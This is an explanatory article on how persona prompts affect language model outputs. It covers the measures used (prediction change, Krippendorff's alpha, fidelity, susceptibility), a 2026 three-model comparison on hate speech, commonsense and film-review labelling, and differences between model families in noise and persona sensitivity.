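# Why persona prompts steer some language models and some tasks more than others

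## What is a persona prompt, and how is its effect measured?

A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next word or piece of a word. What it writes depends on the prompt, the text it is given at the start. A persona prompt is an instruction to answer as a described person, for example "a 25-year-old Caucasian male". Researchers use such prompts to get one model to produce the answers that different people might give. How much the answers change varies with the model and the task. Several common measures don't show whether the answers change in the right direction.

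Yang, Hechtbauer and colleagues (2026), in *Persona Prompting as a Lens on LLM Social Reasoning*, wrote a fairly elaborate prompt for labelling social media posts. Somewhat reworded, and with one of their personas filled in, it runs:

> Put yourself in the place of a real person who is 65 years old. Imagine that this trait has shaped your whole life. How might it colour what you think and feel, what you are sensitive to and how you judge?
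>
> Classify the post below just as this person would, and let that person's background and experience guide you. The categories are: Hate speech, Offensive language, Normal.
>
> First think out loud, step by step, as this person. Then give only a label and a list of the words in the post that led you to it. Stay in character.
>
> Post: [text of the post]

The no-persona baseline gives the same model the same task without the person:

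> Classify the post below. The categories are: Hate speech, Offensive language, Normal.
>
> First think step by step and explain your reasoning. Then give only a label and a list of the words in the post that led you to it.
>
> Post: [text of the post]

Besides giving the age of 65, the persona prompt asks the model to reflect on feelings and sensitivities and forbids it from stepping out of character. Any of these lines could cause a difference between its results and the baseline's. Comparing the 65-year-old persona with a 15-year-old one, with all other wording the same, better isolates the effect of the description.

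Other prompts are much shorter. *Sensitivity, Performance, Robustness* (Beck, Schuff and colleagues, 2023) used a single question asking how a person of a given gender, race, age band, education and political affiliation would rate the toxicity of a text. *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)* (Lutz, Sen and colleagues, 2025) sampled 47 papers and found nine common types of persona prompt. Some tell the model that it is the person, some ask it to think of such a person, and some set up an interview. The prompt may identify the person by a plain description, a list of attributes or just a surname.

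### From chatbots to survey respondents

The idea of a persona came from research on dialogue systems, according to *Two Tales of Persona in LLMs* (Tseng, Huang and colleagues, 2024). Chatbots trained on conversations from thousands of different speakers had no consistent personality. In *Personalizing Dialogue Agents*, Zhang, Dinan and colleagues (2018) tried to fix this by paying crowdworkers to write 1,155 short character profiles ("I am a vegetarian. I like swimming.") and pairing workers to chat in character. For one of the models they trained on these chats, they put the profile in front of the input text. Commercial chatbots had personas too. XiaoIce's designers built its persona around an 18-year-old girl, according to *Building Better AI Agents* (2024).

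Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2022), in *Out of One, Many*, applied the idea to social science. They took the background data of real participants in large American surveys and turned each record into a first-person backstory that gave the speaker's ideology, party, race, sex and so on. They then had GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, continue the text with an answer, and called the results silicon samples. They argued that a model has many biases rather than one, and that a backstory selects among them. In one test, human judges thought that a person had written 61.7% of the word lists by real respondents and 61.2% of those by GPT-3.

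Simulated surveys remain a main use of persona prompts, along with predicting votes, annotation (labelling texts in place of human annotators), and role-play. The literature survey *From Persona to Personalization* (2024) covers game characters and digital clones of individuals as well as demographic personas. Tseng and colleagues distinguish all these uses from personalization, in which the persona describes the user and the model adapts to it.

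Researchers still simulate respondents with newer models, and doubts about the practice remain. *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling* (2026) compared two ways of simulating respondents with GPT 5.4 and found that both diverged meaningfully from the human samples.

### What the measures measure

Prediction change is the share of items whose label differs between the persona prompt and the baseline. Beck and colleagues compared the baseline label with the majority label across several profiles, so in their version, personas that change labels in opposite directions can cancel out. The measure doesn't use correct answers. It also picks up run-to-run noise, the variation between repeated answers to the same prompt.

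Inter-persona agreement measures how consistently one model gives the same answers under different personas, without comparing those answers to the baseline. If every persona changed every baseline label in the same way, prediction change would be total, but inter-persona agreement would still be perfect.

Researchers usually express this agreement as Krippendorff's alpha, a statistic for checking whether human coders apply a set of categories consistently. Each persona counts as a coder. Alpha compares the disagreement observed between coders, D_o, with the disagreement D_e that would arise if they handed out labels at random in the same overall proportions:

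α = 1 − D_o / D_e

An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means agreement no better than chance, and a negative value means systematic disagreement. Because alpha corrects for chance, it can be much lower than the raw rate of agreement. In *Assessing Questionable and Responsible Research Practices in Psychology Master's Theses*, pairs of coders agreed for 83% of theses on whether the student had reported an effect size, but alpha was only 0.66. These figures would be consistent with a chance disagreement rate of 50%, since 1 − 0.17/0.5 = 0.66.

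*K-Alpha Calculator* (Marzi, Balzano and Marchiori, 2024) gives the usual thresholds for alpha: 0.80 or more is satisfactory, 0.67 to 0.79 supports tentative conclusions, and anything lower is poor. These ratings suit work in which agreement is the goal. When alpha is used to compare personas, a value of 0.90 means that swapping the persona barely changed the labels, which is a bad result for anyone who wanted different perspectives. A low alpha is ambiguous because the statistic does not distinguish systematic bias from random effects, as *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* points out. A model that is consistently harsher under one persona can get the same score as a model whose labels vary from run to run.

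Accuracy against a pooled human label is the share of items on which the model's label matches a single label derived from several annotators, usually by majority vote. Pooling discards the minority view, so it is an odd way to evaluate a technique meant to bring out different views. Beck and colleagues therefore also compared models' labels with the spread of the annotators' labels and, on two datasets, with those of the individual annotator whose profile was in the prompt. Over-flagging is the error of labelling a text as more harmful than human annotators did.

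Fidelity is how closely answers given under a persona match those of real people who fit it. Yang and colleagues compared labels given under a persona with those of six annotator groups, split by age and ethnicity. They did this only for commonsense questions and film reviews, because their hate speech data did not record who the annotators were. Lutz and colleagues measured the distance between a model's distribution of survey answers and that of the matching group in the United States. Argyle and colleagues used a stricter standard, "algorithmic fidelity", which requires the relationships between ideas, attitudes and background to mirror those in the human group. A model that matched a group's average on every question could still fail if, for example, religion and voting were correlated among the people but not in the simulation.

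Susceptibility is how far a model's average answer moves when the persona changes. Steerability is a model's ability to express a specified view when told to. A model might be steerable but not susceptible, arguing a conservative case well on request but giving the same ratings whether the prompt describes a conservative or a liberal.

### Ten posts, three personas, two models

An invented example shows how much results can differ depending on the measure. A group of women over 60 and a larger mixed panel each label ten posts as H (hateful) or N (not hateful). The panel's majority label for each post is the pooled label. Models A and B give identical labels without a persona. Each model then labels the posts under three personas: a 65-year-old woman, a 25-year-old man and a 40-year-old woman.

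| Labels by | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women over 60 | H | H | H | H | H | N | N | N | N | N |
| Pooled panel | N | H | H | N | H | H | N | N | N | N |
| A and B, no persona | H | H | H | N | N | N | N | N | H | H |
| A, woman of 65 | N | H | H | H | N | H | N | N | N | H |
| A, man of 25 | N | H | H | H | N | N | H | N | H | N |
| A, woman of 40 | H | H | N | H | N | H | N | N | N | H |
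| B, woman of 65 | H | H | H | H | N | N | N | N | N | H |
| B, man of 25 | H | H | H | H | N | N | N | N | H | H |
| B, woman of 40 | H | H | H | H | N | N | N | N | H | H |

The persona of a 65-year-old woman, which fits the human group, changes four of model A's ten labels, a prediction change of 40%. Two of the changes (posts 4 and 9) make A agree with the real women and two (posts 1 and 6) make it disagree, so A matches them on six posts both before and after. In model B the same persona changes only two labels, a prediction change of 20%, but both changes make B agree with the women, so its matches rise from six to eight.

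Accuracy against the pooled label gives the opposite result. A's score rises from five correct to seven because the panel happens to disagree with the older women about posts 1 and 6, while B's score stays at five.

Alpha compares how often pairs of personas disagree with how often they would disagree by chance. Three personas make three pairs on each post, or 30 in all. Model A's personas disagree in 12 of the 30 pairs (0.40), against about 0.52 by chance, so its alpha is 0.23. Model B's disagree in 2 of the 30 (0.07), against about 0.51, so its alpha is 0.87. Model B came closer to the people described, although its alpha alone would suggest that it ignores personas. The majority vote that Beck and colleagues used would also hide part of B's response to personas. Only one of B's three personas changes the label on post 9, so the vote restores the baseline label there and B's prediction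 change falls to 10%.

With ten posts, of course, a gain of two could be noise. Yang and colleagues used 500 posts and ran every prompt three times.

### Families, training and written reasoning

A model family is a developer's line of models, such as Claude, Qwen or Llama, that share much of their data and training. Lutz and colleagues, for example, tested five models from three families (Llama-3, OLMo-2 and Gemma-3). Two models from one family support a general claim less strongly than two from different families, since a quirk in the shared data would appear in both. Comparing families also has a weakness, because data, size and training methods all differ at once.

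Developers train a language model in stages. In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next word across a huge body of text. This is already enough for a prompt to have an effect. Argyle and colleagues give the example that after "Can you come" the word "home" is likely and "bananas" is not, while changing "come" to "eat" reverses the two; a backstory shifts the probabilities of opinions in the same way. Everything after pre-training is called post-training. In instruction tuning, developers train the model on tasks phrased as instructions, together with good responses. Flan-T5, one of the models that Beck and colleagues tested, was trained on 1,836 such tasks. In preference learning, people or other models compare alternative answers, and training makes the preferred kind more likely. Safety tuning, the part of post-training that aims to prevent harmful output, can use either method,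 so its effects are hard to separate from those of post-training in general. Hu and Collier (2024), in *Quantifying the Persona Effect in LLM Simulations*, included Llama-2-70b both with and without its chat tuning, and comparing the two at least holds pre-training fixed.

Chain of thought is reasoning that a model writes out before its final answer. Some models do this because their developers trained them to, and others only when the prompt asks for it, as both prompts above do. Researchers can look for a persona effect in both the reasoning and the label, since a persona may change either, both or neither. The prompts above also ask for a rationale, which is the list of words in a text that a model or annotator marks as the reason for a label. Yang and colleagues caution that rationales obtained by prompting may not reflect what happens inside the model, and the same seems true of written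 reasoning.

### Subjective is not the same as sensitive

A subjective task is one on which competent human annotators disagree. A socially sensitive topic is one that touches protected groups, politics, religion or harm, even if annotators agree on the answer. Judging whether a joke about an ethnic group is offensive is both subjective and sensitive. Rating the politeness of a work email is subjective but hardly sensitive. Checking whether a post mentions Islam by name involves a sensitive topic but is not subjective. Classifying a review that calls a film dull and overlong as favourable or unfavourable is neither subjective nor sensitive.

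A topic's sensitivity is only loosely connected to how much human annotators agree when labelling it. Beck and colleagues report an alpha between annotators of 0.13 for a collection of online comments rated for toxicity and 0.59 for a collection of tweets labelled for racism and sexism, although both topics are sensitive. Agreement also depends on how a dataset was made. One collection of tweets on contentious subjects had an alpha of 0.58, but its creators had discarded every tweet on which fewer than 60% of annotators agreed.

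In many comparisons, a task's subjectivity and sensitivity vary together. Of the three tasks Yang and colleagues chose, hate speech detection is the most subjective and the most sensitive, while sentiment analysis of film reviews is the least subjective and involves little sensitive content. A larger persona effect on hate speech detection in that design could come from either property.

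## What did the 2026 comparison of three models find?

Yang and colleagues ran their prompts from the start of the previous section on three models and three tasks. On hate speech, the most subjective task, about half the personas improved one model, mostly by making it less likely to label harmless posts as harmful, while most personas made another model worse. These figures support a narrower claim than the paper's headline result, which is that personas improve classification on this task.

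### The design

The paper, which appeared in March 2026, compared OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B (released in August 2025), Alibaba's Qwen3-32B (April 2025) and Mistral's Mistral-Medium. Its results therefore predate the models of 2026. GPT-OSS and Qwen3 write out a chain of thought by default, while Mistral-Medium does so only on request.

The hate speech posts came from *HateXplain* (Mathew, Saha and colleagues, 2020), a dataset of 20,148 posts from Twitter and Gab, another social network. Three crowdworkers labelled each post as hate speech, offensive or normal, and the majority label became the official one. Mathew and colleagues set aside 919 posts that received three different labels. The workers also named the groups each post targeted, and for hateful and offensive posts they highlighted the words that justified the label.

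Yang and colleagues had each model label 500 of these posts under 21 personas, each with a single attribute. The personas covered three ages (15, 35 and 65), three levels of education, two genders, three races, three political views, five religious positions including atheism, and two levels of loneliness. They included loneliness, an unusual choice, because they reasoned that lonely people are more likely to take a neutral or ambiguous remark as hostile.

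The other two tasks were CoS-E, a set of multiple-choice commonsense questions, and SST-2, sentences from film reviews that the model had to rate as positive, negative or neither. For these tasks, each of the 12 personas combined one of three ethnicities, an age (25 or 45) and one of two genders, such as a 25-year-old Hispanic woman. Yang and colleagues chose the personas to fit the human labels in Thorn Jakobsen, Cabello and Søgaard (2023), *Being Right for Whose Right Reasons?*, in which one person from each of the six age and ethnic groups labelled each of 500 commonsense questions and 263 film-review sentences.

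Yang and colleagues ran every prompt three times, so the hate speech task alone required 31,500 answers per model, not counting the baseline. They used bootstrap confidence intervals to judge whether a persona's score really differed from the baseline's. A bootstrap redraws the sample of items many times, with replacement, and recalculates the score each time to show how much the score depends on which items were sampled.

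### Hate speech labels, model by model

The table gives each model's score without a persona, then its average score across all personas. The hate speech column uses macro-F1, which averages the F1 scores for the three labels so that a rare label counts as much as a common one. A label's F1 score falls when a model applies the label to a post where it doesn't belong or misses a post that should have it.

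| Model | Hate speech (macro-F1) | Commonsense (accuracy, %) | Film reviews (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 48.8 → 48.4 | 70.5 → 70.4 | 95.7 → 96.1 |
| Mistral-Medium | 45.6 → 45.9 | 71.0 → 70.3 | 96.0 → 95.2 |
| Qwen3-32B | 50.9 → 43.8 | 70.4 → 69.1 | 95.4 → 92.1 |

Yang and colleagues tested 21 personas individually and found that 11 significantly improved Mistral's hate speech labels, while 16 significantly worsened Qwen3's. The personas had little effect on GPT-OSS. At the 5% significance threshold, chance alone would make about one persona in 21 look significant, so it is unlikely to explain the counts for Mistral and Qwen3. Each model's 21 comparisons share one baseline, so an unusually high or low baseline score would bias them all in the same direction. But Mistral's baseline was fairly steady, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points of macro-F1.

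Qwen3 without a persona has the highest figure in the hate speech column. The model that gained from personas had the lowest baseline, and its average with personas was still below the other two models' baselines.

Yang and colleagues measured how much the labels depended on the model's persona by calculating inter-persona agreement (alpha) separately for each attribute, comparing, for instance, the three ages with each other. Alpha was between 0.81 and 0.86 for GPT-OSS. For Mistral it was between 0.83 and 0.89, except on political views, where it dropped to 0.57. Qwen3's values were much lower, from 0.52 to 0.66.

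Real annotators agree far less than the personas of GPT-OSS or Mistral do. Mathew and colleagues report an alpha of 0.46 for their crowdworkers, and *Disagreeing Rationales* (Muscato, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports 0.42 for the same dataset. Some human disagreement is surely carelessness, which nobody would want a model to imitate, but carelessness seems unlikely to explain a gap this large. Only Qwen3's personas come close to the human level of disagreement, and their macro-F1 fell by seven points. Qwen3 may be responding strongly to personas in ways the annotators wouldn't share, or its labels may simply become erratic.

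Politics was the attribute with the clearest pattern. These are the shares of the 500 posts that each model gave each label:

| Model and persona | Hate speech | Offensive | Normal |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS, left-wing | 52% | 22% | 26% |
| GPT-OSS, centrist | 47% | 28% | 25% |
| GPT-OSS, right-wing | 46% | 25% | 29% |
| Mistral, left-wing | 53% | 35% | 12% |
| Mistral, centrist | 24% | 57% | 18% |
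| Mistral, right-wing | 32% | 46% | 21% |
| Qwen3, left-wing | 30% | 56% | 13% |
| Qwen3, centrist | 16% | 63% | 21% |
| Qwen3, right-wing | 24% | 51% | 25% |

In every model, the left-wing persona used the label "hate speech" most often. Switching from the left-wing to the right-wing persona cut hate speech labels by 21 percentage points in Mistral, but by only 6 in GPT-OSS and Qwen3. In Mistral and Qwen3, the centrist persona used the label least, though it would have fallen in the middle if the personas' labeling rates had followed a simple left-to-right scale.

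A high alpha can hide such shifts, so Yang and colleagues used the Stuart-Maxwell test, which checks whether two sets of labels for the same items use the categories in different proportions. They ran it on each of the 24 pairs of personas that share an attribute, with a stricter threshold for attributes that have more pairs. In Mistral, 21 of the 24 pairs differed significantly, compared with 17 in Qwen3 and 8 in GPT-OSS. So Mistral's personas agreed on most posts but disagreed in consistent directions on the rest.

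### Where the improvement comes from

The strongest evidence for the headline claim comes from a different measure, mean absolute error. It treats the labels as steps on a scale of severity (normal, offensive, hate speech) and averages how many steps the model's label is from the official one. If each step counts as one point, a score of 100% means the labels are one step off on average. Mistral's error fell from 71.7% without a persona to 55.1% with its best persona, an atheist, but its average macro-F1 rose by only 0.3 points.

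Part of the discrepancy comes from comparing the best persona with an average. Picking the best of 21 personas after seeing the results is bound to make it look better than it is, although the atheist persona was not a lone outlier, since the "not lonely" persona had an error of 55.2% and the white persona 56.4%. Mistral's macro-F1 scores under personas also had a standard deviation of 3.9 points, much larger than the baseline's, so some personas probably helped and others hurt even though the average did not change.

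The two measures also differ in that only mean absolute error accounts for how far a wrong label is from the right one. Suppose a model labels ten normal posts as hate speech, but with a persona it labels them as offensive instead. Its mean absolute error on these posts halves, from two steps to one, but all ten labels are still wrong. A persona that only makes a model's labels milder can therefore cut the error a lot without making many more of them correct.

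The personas that helped Mistral and GPT-OSS seem to have done so mostly by reducing over-flagging. Yang and colleagues broke the errors down by the kind of group each post targeted, and 294 of the 500 posts had no target. Most of these are officially labeled normal, and a model can only get a normal post wrong by rating it too harshly. Under the "not lonely" persona, Mistral's error on the untargeted posts fell from 96.7% to 70.9%. Weighted by the number of posts, this drop accounts for about nine-tenths of the persona's total improvement. The same calculation also gives about nine-tenths for GPT-OSS under its best persona, a Black person.

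With the "not lonely" persona, Qwen3's error on untargeted posts also fell, from 75.8% to 69.4%. But its error across all 500 posts barely changed, from 58.8% to 58.7%, so additional errors on the other posts must have roughly offset the improvement. One explanation is that this persona made Qwen3's judgments milder as well. Mildness helps a model that starts out very harsh, as Mistral did, but may bring no overall benefit to one that starts out less harsh and begins to miss real abuse. Three models are too few to establish this, but it would explain at least some of the difference between them even if Mistral is no better at interpreting personas.

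Even with personas, all three models were still too harsh on average. In the full dataset, the official label is "normal" for about 41% of the posts that have a majority label. None of the political personas in the table above used that label for more than 29% of posts, so if the sample of 500 is even roughly similar to the full dataset, they all used it too rarely.

The identity in the prompt also seems to matter less than one might expect. The best personas mostly stayed the same regardless of the target of the post, although they should have changed if personas improved the labels by supplying a relevant perspective. For Mistral, the atheist, "not lonely" and white personas were the best three overall, on posts about race and on posts about religion. For GPT-OSS, the Black persona came first or second in every category, and neither the Muslim nor the Jewish persona made the top three on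 posts about religion, though both did overall. The "not lonely" persona gives little information about a person, but it helped Mistral as much as the atheist persona did. This suggests that some of the gain came from the surrounding instructions, which the baseline prompt lacks, and not from the trait. Those instructions can't fully explain the results, because all 21 personas had them and only 11 led to a significant improvement.

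The official labels in this comparison are majority votes, so a model that perfectly reproduced how Muslims read posts about Islam might lose points where their reading differs from the majority's.

### How far to trust the official labels

Each post has three annotators, so one person's vote often decides its official label. Some of these labels look strange, such as the hate speech label on a post in the sample remarking that white South Africans manage to look corporate in their swimming costumes.

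In *Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection*, Eilertsen, Bjørgfinsdóttir and colleagues (2025) trained a small language model on HateXplain, examined its predictions and identified 335 test posts, roughly a sixth of the test set, whose labels looked inconsistent. Leaving these out raised the model's macro-F1 from 68.2 to 79.6. This gain probably overstates the effect of bad labels, because removing posts found by examining a model's mistakes tends to raise its score even if the labels were right. Eilertsen and colleagues also accept that some of the inconsistencies may reflect legitimate disagreement. Still, some of the posts counted as over-flagged in the comparison of three models may be harmful ones that the crowdworkers missed.

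Small models trained on the dataset reach a macro-F1 of about 69 or 70 in the tests that Muscato and colleagues report, while the three prompted models score between 44 and 51. Some gap is expected, because the test posts differ and training on the dataset teaches a model its annotators' habits. But a gap of about 20 points suggests that the prompted models also drew the lines between categories in different places from the annotators. The prompts may have contributed, because Yang and colleagues gave the models only the names of the categories, whereas Mathew and colleagues gave their workers definitions and examples. Without a definition of where "offensive" ends and "hate speech" begins, a model may label posts too harshly, and a persona may shift the boundary.

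### The words behind the labels

Yang and colleagues scored the models' rationales by their overlap with the words that human annotators had highlighted. On hate speech, no persona, including those that had improved Mistral's labels, significantly improved any model's rationales, and several personas made them significantly worse.

Average scores for rationales fell slightly, from 66.1 to 64.6 for Mistral, from 67.7 to 66.2 for Qwen3 and from 69.6 to 69.2 for GPT-OSS. Yang and colleagues describe a critical trade-off between better labels and worse rationales, which seems a bit strong for such small average losses. Only Mistral's labels improved, and Qwen3's got worse.

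Personas lowered Mistral's rationale scores more when the prompt didn't include instructions to think step by step. The average score then fell from 67.6 without a persona to 60.3 with one, while the macro-F1 of its labels rose from 44.3 to 47.2. This is the best macro-F1 support for the headline claim and the clearest case of a trade-off, but it comes from a single model and a variant of the prompt. Without step-by-step instructions, Qwen3's macro-F1 still dropped by six points under personas, and GPT-OSS's still barely changed.

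### Commonsense questions and film reviews

On the other two tasks, no persona produced a significant gain in any model. Most of the differences for GPT-OSS and Mistral were too small to distinguish from zero. Qwen3 again performed significantly worse under some personas. Its largest loss, 9.2% on film reviews, came when the prompt described a young Black woman.

Agreement between personas was also higher on commonsense questions and film reviews than on hate speech. Across all 12 personas, alpha for the labels ranged from 0.88 to 0.95 on commonsense questions and from 0.84 to 0.98 on film reviews, with Qwen3 lowest on both. Each model's lowest alpha on these tasks was higher than its highest alpha for any attribute on hate speech.

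The people the personas were meant to represent agreed much less than the personas did. Thorn Jakobsen and colleagues found that their six annotators all chose the same label for 152 of the 263 film-review sentences and for only 161 of the 500 commonsense questions. The commonsense result counts against the idea that personas matter wherever people disagree, because the personas gave nearly identical answers even though people disagreed about most of the questions. Having five answers to choose from may partly explain the disagreement among people.

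These two datasets also allow a check of fidelity. For each of the 36 combinations of model, task and human group, Yang and colleagues list the persona whose labels best matched the group's. That persona had the group's age band and ethnicity in 4 cases. Two of the 12 personas fit each group, so choosing at random would produce about 6 matches. In half of the cases, even the best persona agreed with the group less than the same model did with no persona. Where the best persona did better, the gain was at most 1.5 percentage points.

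So there is no sign here that describing a person brings the model's answers closer to those of similar people. The test is rough because each "group" label on an item is one person's choice, and that person may not represent, say, Hispanic people over 37 well. But with hundreds of items per group, a strong effect should still have shown up.

The models matched some groups better than others. Without a persona, GPT-OSS agreed with older Black annotators on 75.2% of the commonsense questions and with older white annotators on 74.4%, compared with about 67% for each of the three younger groups. Personas did not remove this kind of gap in any of the models.

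In all three models, personas agreed much less on hate speech than on commonsense or film reviews, which suggests that personas have more influence on hate speech. But the tasks also used different personas. Only the hate speech personas included political views and religion, which Yang and colleagues chose because they expected them to be divisive. Politics can't explain the whole difference, because the hate speech personas that differed only in age, race or gender also agreed less than the composite personas did on the other tasks. However, the two sets used different ages and ethnic groups, and a persona with one attribute may not work like a composite persona with three. Film reviews also had baselines above 95, which left little room for personas to have an effect. Yang and colleagues did not run the 12 composite personas on the 500 hate speech posts, which would have separated the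 effect of the task from that of the persona set.

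## Do model families respond differently to personas?

The three models in the previous section came from three developers, and the same personas had different effects on each. Comparisons with more models also find differences between families, most clearly in how much a model's answers vary when the prompt stays the same. Families seem to differ less in how far personas move a model's average answer, and most comparisons have too few models per family to measure this well.

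### Seventeen models from 2022 and 2023

Beck and colleagues ran the largest early comparison, with 17 instruction-tuned models from six families. Each model labelled 1,000 texts from each of seven datasets for toxicity, hate speech, sentiment or stance (whether a text supports or opposes something). The researchers paired each text with five profiles. In two datasets, these described the people who had originally labelled the text. The other five datasets had no such records, so the researchers used profiles from one of the first two.

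Personas changed more labels in Flan-T5 and Tk-Instruct (both built on Google's T5) and Dolly-V2 (built on Pythia) than in Meta's OPT-IML or InstructGPT, the version of GPT-3 that OpenAI trained on human preferences. The amount of instruction tuning doesn't explain this difference by itself, since OPT-IML was tuned on slightly more tasks than Flan-T5.

Labels changed most often, more than 80% of the time, for the smallest Dolly-V2 model (2.8 billion parameters) on the two datasets with five possible labels. Random labelling would change about as many, because two labels drawn at random from five differ 80% of the time. Most Dolly-V2 and Tk-Instruct models also did no better than random guessing when Beck and colleagues compared the models' labels with those of individual annotators. The largest changes in the study may therefore come from a model that could hardly do the task.

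Run-to-run noise can't explain the changes in the open models. For these, the researchers always took the most probable of the possible labels, so the same prompt always gave the same label. But the persona prompt was worded differently from the baseline, and a weak model may switch labels after almost any change of wording.

None of the 7,000 texts in Beck and colleagues' study had its label changed in all 17 models. If every model changed half its labels and all texts were equally easy to change, only about one text in 130,000 would change in all 17. The result is therefore weak evidence for their conclusion that the choice of model matters a great deal, though it does suggest that no text was almost certain to change whatever the model.

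Models whose labels changed more did not improve more in accuracy. The correlation was slightly negative and not significant at the 5% level (−0.16, p = 0.08). InstructGPT gained most from personas and Flan-T5 gained least. When the prompt described the actual annotator, InstructGPT's accuracy in predicting that person's labels rose from 43% to 44% on toxicity and from 34% to 37% on sentiment. The accuracy of the 30-billion-parameter OPT-IML rose from 42% to 45% on toxicity and from 28% to 32% on sentiment.

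Flan-T5 models gain little accuracy from personas, but they can still help find contested texts. The largest one was the best at predicting which texts human annotators would disagree about. The researchers checked whether the model's labels differed across profiles, and this matched human disagreement with an average F1 score of 0.62.

### How much disagreement can chance produce?

Researchers now often generate a model's words partly at random, as in ordinary use, so its answers vary from run to run. If a model gives each post its usual label 80% of the time and one other label the remaining 20%, and personas have no effect at all, the labels from two personas will still differ on 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 32% of posts. With three personas, all the labels will match on 0.8³ + 0.2³ = 52% of posts, so at least one will differ on 48%. With five personas, at least one will differ on 67%.

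For each attribute, Yang and colleagues reported the share of their 500 hate speech posts whose label varied with the persona. The last column of this table shows the share the example above would produce with the same number of personas.

| Attribute (number of personas) | GPT-OSS | Mistral | Qwen3 | Noise alone, 80% example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender (2) | 14.8% | 16.6% | 28.0% | 32% |
| Loneliness (2) | 14.4% | 13.4% | 36.8% | 32% |
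| Age (3) | 17.6% | 17.8% | 45.6% | 48% |
| Education (3) | 22.6% | 23.8% | 51.4% | 48% |
| Race (3) | 23.8% | 26.8% | 45.8% | 48% |
| Political view (3) | 26.2% | 49.6% | 56.4% | 48% |
| Religion (5) | 29.8% | 36.4% | 59.2% | 67% |

Qwen3's rates closely resemble the example's, so its 59% rate for religion, which sounds like a large persona effect, could arise with no persona effect at all. The 80% is only an illustration, and the resemblance doesn't prove that Qwen3 is that noisy.

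The attributes are also hard to compare because they have different numbers of personas. If personas disagree only because noise switches posts between two labels, three personas will disagree on 1.5 times as many posts as two, however noisy the model is. Applied to the gender rates, this predicts 22% for GPT-OSS, 25% for Mistral and 42% for Qwen3 on any attribute with three personas. The rates for age, education and race are all within ten points of these predictions. Politics exceeds them by 4 points in GPT-OSS, 14 in Qwen3 and 25 in Mistral. For religion, which has five personas, the same reasoning predicts a range, because the rate depends on how unevenly the noise is spread over the posts. The range for Qwen3 is 53% to 60%, and the actual rate falls within the predicted range in all three models. Gender may have some real effect, so this calculation doesn't show how much of the disagreement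 is noise. But religion's higher rates alone are not evidence that religion matters more than gender.

The amount of noise in the rates also depends on how Yang and colleagues combined their three runs. Every rate is a multiple of 0.2%, or one post in 500, which suggests that each persona had a single label per post. That label could have come from one run or from a majority vote over all three. A majority vote would remove some of the noise. In the example, it would produce the usual label about 90% of the time, and the rates for two, three and five personas would drop to 19%, 28% and 42%.

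The paper's error scores allow a rough estimate of the actual noise. For each model, Yang and colleagues report how much the mean absolute error varied over three runs of the baseline and of the three best personas. If each noisy label moves by one step on the severity scale and posts vary independently, this variation implies that two runs of an identical prompt disagree on about 27% of posts in Qwen3, 13% in GPT-OSS and 6% in Mistral. These figures rest on very few runs and could easily be off by a factor of two. If they are roughly right and each label came from a single run, noise could account for nearly all the disagreement between the male and female personas in Qwen3 and GPT-OSS, but not in Mistral.

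Noise has no consistent direction, so it should rarely make two personas use the labels in significantly different proportions. The Stuart-Maxwell tests, which compare these proportions, found a gender difference only in Mistral. They found political differences in all three models, and Qwen3 also differed significantly on 7 of the 10 pairs of religious positions. So personas do affect Qwen3's labels, but its disagreement rates probably make the effect look larger than it is.

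### Noise and susceptibility on moral questions

Costa, Alves and Vicente (2025), in *Moral Susceptibility and Robustness under Persona Role-Play in Large Language Models*, measured noise and persona effects separately. The May 2026 revision covers 15 models from 2024 or 2025, in six families: Claude, DeepSeek, Gemini, GPT-4, Grok and Llama.

Each model answered the 30 items of the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, a standard survey in moral psychology, while playing 100 different personas. The items cover five moral foundations: harm, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. Half ask how relevant a consideration is to deciding what is right or wrong, and half ask how much the respondent agrees with a statement, all on a scale from 0 to 5. Each model answered every item ten times per persona, for a total of 30,000 answers per model.

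The personas are mostly occupations and interests, such as a senior tour guide who specialises in Himalayan flora or a hardcore fan of a Utah football club. Few are demographic categories like those in the hate speech comparison, so the two studies may measure different kinds of effect.

For persona p and question q, let ȳ_pq be the average of the ten ratings and u_pq their standard deviation. Robustness (R) and susceptibility (S) are then:

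R = 1 / (average of u_pq over all personas and questions)

S = average over questions of the standard deviation of ȳ_pq across personas

Robustness is the inverse of run-to-run noise, so a model whose ratings typically vary by 0.1 points between repeats has a robustness of 10. To estimate the uncertainty of S, Costa and colleagues split the personas into equal groups and calculated the spread in each group.

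Two models show why it helps to average repeated answers first. On the authority questions, DeepSeek V3 has a robustness of 2.45 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 has one of 80, which means that their repeated ratings vary by about 0.41 and 0.01 points. Their susceptibilities are 0.77 and 0.87. Had the researchers asked each question only once, noise would have raised DeepSeek's spread to about 0.87 too, and the two models would have looked the same. (The gap between 0.77 and 0.87 is itself not much larger than its margin of error.)

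Costa and colleagues found that model family explains about 96% of the variance in the logarithm of robustness. The two Claude models are by far the most robust, while the DeepSeek, Grok and Llama models are the least robust. On the purity questions, robustness ranges from 2.2 for DeepSeek V3 to 147 for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

Susceptibility varies much less. The highest value on the purity questions, 1.41 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, is less than twice the lowest, 0.81 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Here the family effect is 0.539, with a p-value of 0.137.

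That p-value doesn't show that family is irrelevant, because the study could easily have missed a substantial family effect. If 0.539 is a share of variance, like the 96%, then family accounts for more than half of the differences in susceptibility. But five of the six families contain only two models. Sorting the 15 models at random into six groups of the same sizes would account for about 36% of the variance on average, and family would have to account for about 66% to reach significance at the 5% level in a standard analysis of variance.

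Gemini 2.5 Flash has the highest susceptibility on both authority and purity, while the smaller Flash Lite is near the bottom on authority. This pair also accounts for more than 60% of the variation within families in the published scores for each of these two foundations.

### What changed between versions

The first version of the study, from late 2025, also included three GPT-5 models. It reported that model family had a mild effect on susceptibility and size had a clear one, with larger models in a family being more susceptible. The revised scores for authority and purity still show this size effect in the OpenAI and Google models. The other families are less consistent. Grok 4 Fast is more susceptible than the full Grok 4 on both foundations, and which of the two Llama models is more susceptible depends on the foundation.

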